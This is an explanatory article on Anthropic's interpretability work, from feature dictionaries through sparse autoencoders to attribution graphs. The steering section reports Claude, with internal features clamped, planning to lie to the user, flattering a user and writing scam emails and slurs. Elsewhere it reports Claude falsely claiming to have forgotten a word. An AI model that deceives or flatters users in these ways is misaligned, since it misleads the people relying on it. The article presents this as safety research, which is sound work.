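# Anthropic's move from feature dictionaries to attribution-graph studies of Claude's behaviour

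## How a language model computes and what interpretability looks for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out what procedure the network follows. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, has published such research since 2021. In May 2024 its interpretability team reported finding millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three dictionaries built for that model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. Each entry is a pattern of internal activity that tends to occur with one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. Ten months later the team turned to how such concepts combine when Claude does something specific, such as picking a rhyme or declining a question.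 *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

Interpretability research is needed because nobody writes the procedures a language model follows. Engineers write a fairly simple training algorithm, which adjusts a huge number of internal values until the network predicts text well. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

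### From a prompt to the next token

Claude is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. The example throughout is a prompt from Lindsey and colleagues, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Austin". The model produces that word in a single run through its layers, without writing out any reasoning.

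The network starts by swapping each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. Each position in the text keeps its own list from then on, and Elhage and colleagues call that running list the residual stream. In a small model it has hundreds of numbers, in a large one tens of thousands. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that after $L$ rounds of layers the stream at one position is a plain sum (leaving aside some rescaling):

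$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^\ell$ is what the attention layer in round $\ell$ added, and $m^\ell$ is what the MLP layer in that round added. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing itself. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each one consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, collects information from them in proportion, and adds the mixture to the stream:

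$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which are fixed after training, determine which information the head copies and in what form it arrives. It is therefore possible to understand where a head copies from without understanding what it copies, or the reverse.

MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. If the sum is high enough, the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the stream, more strongly the higher the sum; otherwise it stays more or less off. The strength is called the neuron's activation. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons have to share those dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through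 a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and converts it straight back into scores for the next one. Such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", so on the Dallas prompt it would have only the word "is" to go on. In a real transformer, anything about Dallas or capitals has to reach the last position through attention, because no other component carries information between positions. The architecture doesn't determine what arrives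 there. It could be something about Dallas, or an earlier layer could already have turned that into something about Texas.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious place to look for an answer because each one switches on and off separately, and a researcher can collect the texts or images that switch it on and see what they have in common.

Some neurons have a clear meaning on their own. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle and one that detects dog heads in any pose. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they generated images to activate this neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, not a subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such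 a neuron polysemantic. Having several meanings makes the neuron hard to label, and it also makes its connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that connection stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider them one by one.

Individual neurons in language models are also hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the reissued text of the 2024 dictionary study, describes a manual comparison of 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with 50 random dictionary entries. The neurons were markedly harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

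If concepts are spread across neurons, the natural unit is a combination of neurons, which can be represented geometrically as a direction. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a three-neuron network whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 over many texts about cats. Those three numbers define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the more closely the network's current activations align with it, the more strongly they represent "cat". A feature is a direction or unit of this kind that tends to represent one recognisable concept.

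The words "tends to" matter in that definition. Lindsey and colleagues call the notion of a feature fuzzy and say it is still changing with their tools. Astral Codex Ten is harsher, saying that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might activate for anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or for text with no logical connection to God.

Neurons can still be useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects, and that neurons describe the model's activity as sparsely as learned features do. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) points to similar cases in arithmetic, where small sets of neurons carry out rules of thumb such as detecting that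 a number falls in a certain range. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their tracing method would yield useful insights with neurons in place of learned features. These results are compatible with polysemanticity, because a hundred neurons can jointly control verb agreement while each also does unrelated work in other sentences. But they weaken the stronger claim that understanding a language model requires first training a feature dictionary.

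A list of features doesn't show how a network uses them. Olah and colleagues use the word circuit for a set of features and the weighted connections between them that the network uses to compute something. In InceptionV1, for example, features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars. A positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. If the features at both ends of the connections are understandable, a researcher can work out a small algorithm from the weights.

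### Active concepts and the steps that lead to an answer

A perfect dictionary would identify which features are active while Claude processes the Dallas prompt. The list might well include Dallas, Texas, state, capital and Austin, but it wouldn't be enough to conclude that the model works out the state first and then its capital.

The list of active features doesn't show whether the model used Texas to reach Austin. It fits a two-step computation, in which Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. It fits a shortcut equally well. The training text may have linked Dallas, capitals and Austin so often that the network goes directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to Austin, and the Texas feature is active only because Texas often comes up near Dallas. The feature might even help predict a later word and play no part in this one. To tell the two accounts apart, a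 researcher needs to know how the Texas feature affects the answer.

An experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. The prompt was similar to the Dallas one: "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". For every active feature in the middle layer, the researchers set the feature to zero, ran the model again, and measured how much the model's score for "Sacramento" changed relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would write down. But when the features were ranked by activity, the Lakers feature came 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the most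 effect.

The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the same procedure found only features about the wording of the input or output. On every prompt, the procedure measured only how each feature affected the final answer, not how the features affected each other, so it could not show whether the Lakers feature helped produce the California feature or the two arose separately.

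In an intervention, a researcher changes a feature's activity inside the running model, for example by setting it to zero, and observes what happens downstream. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. Two things can occur together because one causes the other or because a third causes both, and observation alone often can't distinguish these cases. If the researcher changes only the feature and the output changes, the feature influences the output.

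The 2024 study describes a feature that responds to errors in code. It was active for a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and for division by zero, but not for the same misspelling in ordinary English. To see how the feature affects the model's output, the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet a correct Python program and held the feature at three times its highest recorded value. The model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on a program that did have a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

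Setting a feature to three times its highest recorded value pushes it to a level the researchers never saw in ordinary text, so the test shows what the feature can do to the model's output but not what it normally does. Switching the feature off on the prompt under study gives more direct evidence of what it does there. Features also differ in how much influence they have. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

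Researchers can test the two accounts of the Dallas prompt by suppressing the Texas features and running the model again. If the answer depends on an intermediate step through Texas, "Austin" should become much less likely. If the network takes the shortcut, the probability of "Austin" should hardly change. Lindsey and colleagues similarly use attribution graphs to form hypotheses about the model's steps, then test them by intervening in the original model.

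### General mechanisms and chosen behaviours

A full account of the Dallas prompt would explain how Claude produces one word after one sentence. That may be all someone wants to know, but someone else may study the prompt to learn whether Claude has a general method for looking up one fact and using it to look up another, which would work equally well for finding the currency of the country containing Lyon.

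Anthropic's search for mechanisms that serve many behaviours is the older of these aims. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, hoping to find simple patterns that would carry over to large models. They found one such pattern in induction heads, attention heads that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In the small models, these heads explain in-context learning, the ability to predict better by using material earlier in the prompt. A later paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the Anthropic team's ongoing collection of its work, explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main source of this ability in transformers generally. Such a mechanism is worth finding because it would be at work in almost any long text, but it may explain only a small part of how a model processes any particular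 one.

Researchers can instead try to explain one chosen behaviour. If a model has just started to give instructions for building a bomb, its developer wants to know why it did so in that case, and a general theory of copying is not much help. But the explanation may not apply to other cases. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, but cannot guarantee it.

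Work on one behaviour sometimes uncovers a general mechanism. The study *Talking Heads* began with a single task in which two language models selectively suppress some of the items in a text. In the mechanism behind this behaviour, early layers write to a small part of the residual stream and later layers read from it. The same mechanism turned out to underlie many other behaviours that involve retrieving something from context, which no one could have known in advance from the first task alone.

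Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs, which cover the features active on one prompt, and what they call global weights, which are connection strengths between features that hold for every prompt. They mostly studied single prompts, and they often found the global weights harder to interpret than the graphs.

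## Toy models of superposition and the first feature dictionaries

Attribution graphs and global weights both describe connections between features, so both require a set of features first. Anthropic's method of finding features grew out of a study of very small networks. In 2022 superposition was already a familiar hypothesis about why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but the company's researchers knew of no clear demonstration that it happens in networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks built small enough to check.

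### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so nobody can check whether it has more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using synthetic data. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature by definition. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates ordinary text, in which most tokens have nothing to do with any particular subject, such as Martin Luther King.

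The network has to pass this list through a bottleneck. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then rebuilds the input from $h$ with the same matrix transposed:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The constants in $b$, known as biases, shift each output up or down, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, in which each feature counts according to its importance $I_i$:

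$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the bottleneck. Features whose directions are at right angles do not interfere with each other, but $m$ dimensions allow only $m$ such directions. If a network stores more than $m$ features, some of them must interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

A toy network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance represented more of the features as they became sparser. When every feature was active all the time, the network gave the two most important features one dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

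Some arithmetic shows why the pentagon pays. Take five equally important features, with directions of length 1 and no bias. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the network computes

$$W^\top W x = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31) \;\rightarrow\; x' = (1,\ 0.31,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.31)$$

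When a network stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions and only the first is active, it recovers that feature exactly but also gives its two neighbours values of 0.31, for a squared error of 0.19. A network that gave its two dimensions to two features and ignored the rest would make no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the other three, an average of 0.6, so the pentagon is better. Without the ReLU it would be worse, because the two values of −0.81 that the ReLU sets to zero would also count as errors and bring the total to 1.5. Elhage and colleagues show that a network with no ReLU never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. Their trained networks also learned slightly negative biases, which reduce the 0.31s, and made the directions a little longer to compensate.

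The pentagon fails when certain features are active together. If the first and third are both at 1, the output is about (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0). The strongest feature in the rebuilt input is the second, which is off, and the squared error is 1.69. Sparsity makes these errors rare enough to tolerate. Elhage and colleagues got a regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and only 2% have two or more. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would have two or more, and the pentagon's errors would outweigh its benefits.

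The change between arrangements is abrupt. When the researchers made only one of the five features rarer, the pentagon stretched a little at first. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and the rare feature was no longer represented. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports something similar in toy models with 1,000 features. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were either almost fully stored or almost entirely absent.

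Large networks can represent far more features than a two-dimensional model can, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could in principle hold an enormous number of features with little interference between any two.

Neurons compute as well as store features, so an explanation of polysemantic neurons has to cover computation too. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second toy network to output the absolute value of each feature. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. The network had 100 features and 40 neurons. When features were always active, each neuron responded to a single feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons began to respond to several, and at extreme sparsity every neuron was highly polysemantic.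 At intermediate sparsity, the network had both kinds of neuron, much like the image and language models that researchers had examined by hand. The team inferred that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron.

Superposition is known to occur in the toy models, because the experimenters know what the features are, but it remains a hypothesis in Claude. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the tidy geometry was partly a peculiarity of the toy models.

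### The hope of a complete list

For safety reasons, Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing can't establish this, because there are always more prompts to try. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could make statements about all of them, and might show that no circuit for deception exists. The list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

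A network's neurons would be a list of its features if there were no superposition. Superposition takes away that list, and even simple checks can mislead. For example, a researcher might record a model's activity on known examples of manipulation and then look for similar activity elsewhere. Directions for unrelated features overlap, as neighbours do in the pentagon, so the activity may look similar even when there is no manipulation. "Toy Models of Superposition" uses the phrase "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers go through all of a model's features one by one.

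One option was to train models without superposition, which Anthropic's researchers tried and abandoned. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains this using a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model predicts that case perfectly and divides its probability equally among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to two situations, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so ordinary language-model training favours a neuron that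 responds to two situations.

The main remaining option was to take a trained model that already had superposition and work out which directions its features use.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A layer with 512 neurons gives 512 numbers per token, and the researcher wants to recover the values of several thousand features from them. Many different combinations of features would generally fit the same numbers. The problem becomes manageable only if the researcher assumes that few features are active at a time, and so looks for a combination that uses few of them. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades under the names compressed sensing and dictionary learning.

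A sparse autoencoder is a fairly crude way to solve it. It has two parts. The encoder takes the model's activity $x$ and computes a value for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to those values to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activity:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

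Here $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $b_i$ and $c$ are biases. Training adjusts all of them to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

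To see what the penalty does, suppose the activity has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the activity on some token is (3, 4), the decoder can rebuild it exactly as 3 of A plus 4 of B, for a penalty of $7\lambda$, or as 5 of C, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. The second penalty is smaller, so training pushes the encoder towards using C alone. An encoder can do this with weights of (5/3, 5/4) and a bias of −5 for C, which give 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 on (3, 4) and zero on (3, 0) or (0, 4). With weights of (1, −3/4) for A and (−4/3, 1) for B, and no bias, both features are zero on (3, 4), but A is still 3 on (3, 0) and B is still 4 on (0, 4).

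The penalty also tends to make a trained autoencoder underestimate how active its features are. In the same example, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 5 if C has its full value of 5. If C is 4.5, the penalty is 4.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.25, for a lower total of 4.75. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists this effect, known as shrinkage, among its problems and describes it as significantly harmful to performance.

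The example also assumes that C is a real feature of the model and not just a convenient shorthand for A and B together. The loss measures only how accurate and short a description is, so we need separate evidence that the description matches the units the model uses.

Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder over stronger methods of dictionary learning, partly because it can handle very large amounts of data and partly because it is weaker. A stronger method might extract features from the model's activity that the model itself could not. An autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can probably extract any feature that the autoencoder can.

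### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* describes Anthropic's first feature dictionaries, which were trained on a tiny transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The researchers recorded the MLP layer's activity on 8 billion tokens and used it to train dictionaries of many sizes, from 512 features to 131,072. They focused on one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. Of these features, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million texts, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

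One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron appears to be this specific to Arabic. The neuron whose activity tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. This is roughly what the toy models would predict, since a text is rarely in two languages at once and features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference.

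The researchers also tested how the feature affects the model's output. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest recorded value, and the model generated text that fitted the feature's label. This was an early, small-scale form of what the team later called feature steering. Because the autoencoder never receives the model's output, this result is evidence that the feature is part of how the model works and isn't merely a pattern in the text.

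The researchers had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse, so they first used human judgment to find out how understandable a typical feature is. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. His scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted the texts that activated the unit, and how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely. He saw examples from the whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one inspects only their strongest responses. He scored 412 slices of activity from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and 0 for neurons, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

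The manual study was small, with 162 units and one annotator, who was also an author. The team used Claude for a larger one. Claude read examples of where a feature was active, wrote an explanation, then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activity on new tokens. Its predictions were markedly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to predict which tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

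Interpretable features could still leave out most of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's benefit. Their largest dictionary, with a weaker sparsity penalty, preserved 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into such percentages, because each additional percentage point may require many more features than the last.

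The team used two comparisons to test whether the features are real. They trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They also shuffled the trained model's weights and built a dictionary for the result, which contained many features for single tokens and others they could not interpret. So the structure comes from what the model learned, not just from the text.

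Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on an open-source one-layer model. He reproduced the core results, but more than half of his features were almost never active, and their encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction. He found the same direction when he trained from different random starts, but could not work out what it meant.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

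Bricken and colleagues expected scale to be the next difficulty, and thought that training a dictionary for a large model might take more compute than training the model itself. Eight months later the team had dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained these on the residual stream halfway through the model instead of an MLP layer. The residual stream has fewer dimensions, so training takes less compute, and the middle of the network seemed a likely place to find abstract concepts.

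In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live features out of the largest dictionary's 34 million.

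Many of these features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activity is almost always on mentions of the bridge, and it responds more weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary on text alone.

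Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The researchers steered the model with these features as they had with the code-error feature. In the most famous case, they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding a transport infrastructure feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. In both cases, the researchers had labelled the feature only from the texts that activate it, and the effect on the output matched the label.

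They found features connected to possible harms in the same way. The steering results included these:

| Feature | Multiple of highest recorded value | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a buffer one byte too short |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user an unmatched genius for "inventing" the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
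| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, which it normally refused to do |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

One experiment instead made the model more honest. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers held this feature at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it was unable to forget. Steering with a feature for openness and honesty also led to a truthful answer.

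*Scaling Monosemanticity* repeatedly warns against reading too much into these results. A model trained on a broad range of text has read countless stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so it would be odd if it had no features for them. Having a feature for lying doesn't mean that the model lies. Forcing the hatred feature to such an extreme doesn't show that Claude produces slurs in normal use, either. The paper says it doesn't show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many might be. It considers it more useful to ask when such features become active, for instance during a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

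An older method tries to find a direction for a concept without a dictionary and with less computation. It takes the model's activity on a few examples of the concept and subtracts its activity on a few counterexamples. The team tried this with the same handful of examples that had led them to some of their features. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most did not steer the model as expected when added to its activity. This is only limited evidence that the dictionary is better, because the older method might improve with more examples. A dictionary can also turn up concepts nobody was looking for, such as the conflict feature in the forgetting experiment, which the researchers had not expected to find.

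### Concepts with no feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and many of the streets within them. The researchers found in the largest dictionary features for only about 60% of the boroughs, so it was missing features for some information the model had learned.

The dictionaries were more likely to miss concepts that rarely appear in text. The team took chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the training data, and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had one, while rarely mentioned elements usually did not. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features in the dictionary. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary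 with roughly a billion working features to have an even chance. The toy models had similarly dropped the rarest features first.

A dictionary's reconstruction can include a concept that has no feature of its own. If one feature stands for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together pick out New York City. But someone who searches the list of features for New York City won't find it, and searching the list was the purpose of the 2022 plan. Proving that a model has no circuit for deception requires all the features. The researchers thought they probably had orders of magnitude too few, even for the single layer they had studied. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of 2024 would take much more computing power than training Claude had taken.

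The features left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. The researchers could check that the Golden Gate Bridge was usually present when its feature was strongly active, but they had no rigorous way to check that the feature was active whenever the bridge came up. They also had no independent standard for judging a dictionary. They used the training loss, which measures accuracy and sparsity, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to look more interpretable.

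One limitation was that the team believed large models often spread a single feature across several layers, since it makes no difference in training exactly which layer does a job. A dictionary for the middle of the residual stream is trained on the sum of everything written so far, so it can capture features spread across earlier layers, but not those that later layers are still building. The paper describes this as a particular obstacle for transcoders, which the team wanted to apply to MLP layers next.

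### Dictionaries in use in 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since turned away from sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic still uses them, mostly for a less ambitious purpose than listing everything in a model. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaved in a worrying way and look at which features were active. Some of these features correspond to general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. The researchers can then check other transcripts for the same features, or include them in an attribution graph.

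Examining a reply with a feature dictionary is laborious because the dictionary describes one token at a time. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply yields 50,000 feature activations. Many of them concern syntax or the choice of a particular word and are irrelevant to safety.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried a simple remedy in the same update. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the average. A reply of any length then has only about as many active features as a single token had before. They trained one such dictionary and one ordinary dictionary on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations.

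In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95. The most active features in the ordinary dictionary are about digits, arithmetic and number systems. The most active feature in the turn-averaged dictionary is about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the transcript would want to know. The improvement persisted on turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

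Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the judge in a broader comparison. It correctly picked out a turn from a set of ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary ones. However, it judged the turn-averaged set to be the more complete description of the turn 77% of the time. Ordinary features often correspond to specific words in the text, which makes a turn easy to recognise but reveals less about what the model did in it.

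## Why a list of features does not explain a behaviour

A dictionary shows which features were active, on single tokens or across whole replies, but not what activated them or what effects they had. To find that out for the Dallas prompt, a researcher has to trace how one feature affects another through the layers between them, and the MLP layers make this hard.

Attention is easier to trace because a head only multiplies and adds once the attention weights for a prompt are fixed. Doubling a feature's contribution to the head's input therefore doubles its contribution to the output. Anthropic's researchers relied on this in 2021 and 2022 when they traced induction heads in small attention-only models.

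An MLP neuron has a threshold, so its output is not simply proportional to its input. Suppose a neuron's input is $T + 2C - 3$, where $T$ is the activity of a Texas feature and $C$ that of a "capital" feature. If $T = 2$ and $C = 0$, the input is −1, the neuron is off, and increasing $T$ slightly changes nothing. If $T = 2$ and $C = 1$, the input is 1, and any increase in $T$ raises the output by the same amount. The Texas feature's effect on the neuron therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. A feature that an autoencoder finds after the layer usually combines very many neurons, each with its own threshold.

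A researcher can measure how one feature affects a later one on a single prompt, but the result may not hold for other prompts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature in one sentence. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames have it in every sentence.

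### The obstacles as Anthropic saw them in 2024

MLP layers were one of several difficulties. In "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah recalled that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem, and might have put scale second. The problem of scale is how to understand a very large model as a whole, even if researchers can break it into understandable pieces. By 2024 Olah thought the field had made enough progress on superposition to ask what else stood in the way. He was fairly optimistic because the remaining problems did not block each other as superposition had, so researchers could work on them in parallel.

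The most obvious remaining problem was that the dictionaries still lacked most features. Olah suspected in the same update that the rarest might be impossible to find without a much more efficient method. Another problem was cross-layer superposition, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which one feature is spread over several layers. Attention heads may share work in a similar way. Millions of features also write to the same residual stream, which connects many pairs that are never active together, so those connections never matter. Ameisen and colleagues later dealt with this problem.

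### Circuits built from autoencoder features

The most direct way to connect features is to train autoencoders throughout a model and estimate how much each feature affects the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues, none of them at Anthropic, did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), first released in March 2024. They used two open models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, with autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer.

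The method takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that measures the behaviour. Here $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For each feature, the researchers want to know how much $m$ would change on the first prompt if the feature had the value it has on the second. An exact answer needs a separate run of the model for every feature, so they estimate it:

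$$m(x \mid a \to a') - m(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

The derivative shows how quickly $m$ responds to a small change in the feature, and the bracket is the size of the actual change. Two forward runs and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. The estimate was too low for parts of the earliest layers, so the researchers used a slower version that averages the derivative over ten points between $a$ and $a'$. They estimated the effects of features on each other in a similar way and discarded the weak ones. The resulting graph contains the remaining features and connections, along with error nodes for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

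To check a graph, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. About 100 nodes preserved most of Pythia's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, and about 500 did the same for Gemma. When they used neurons instead of features, preserving half of that ability took roughly 1,500 nodes for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma.

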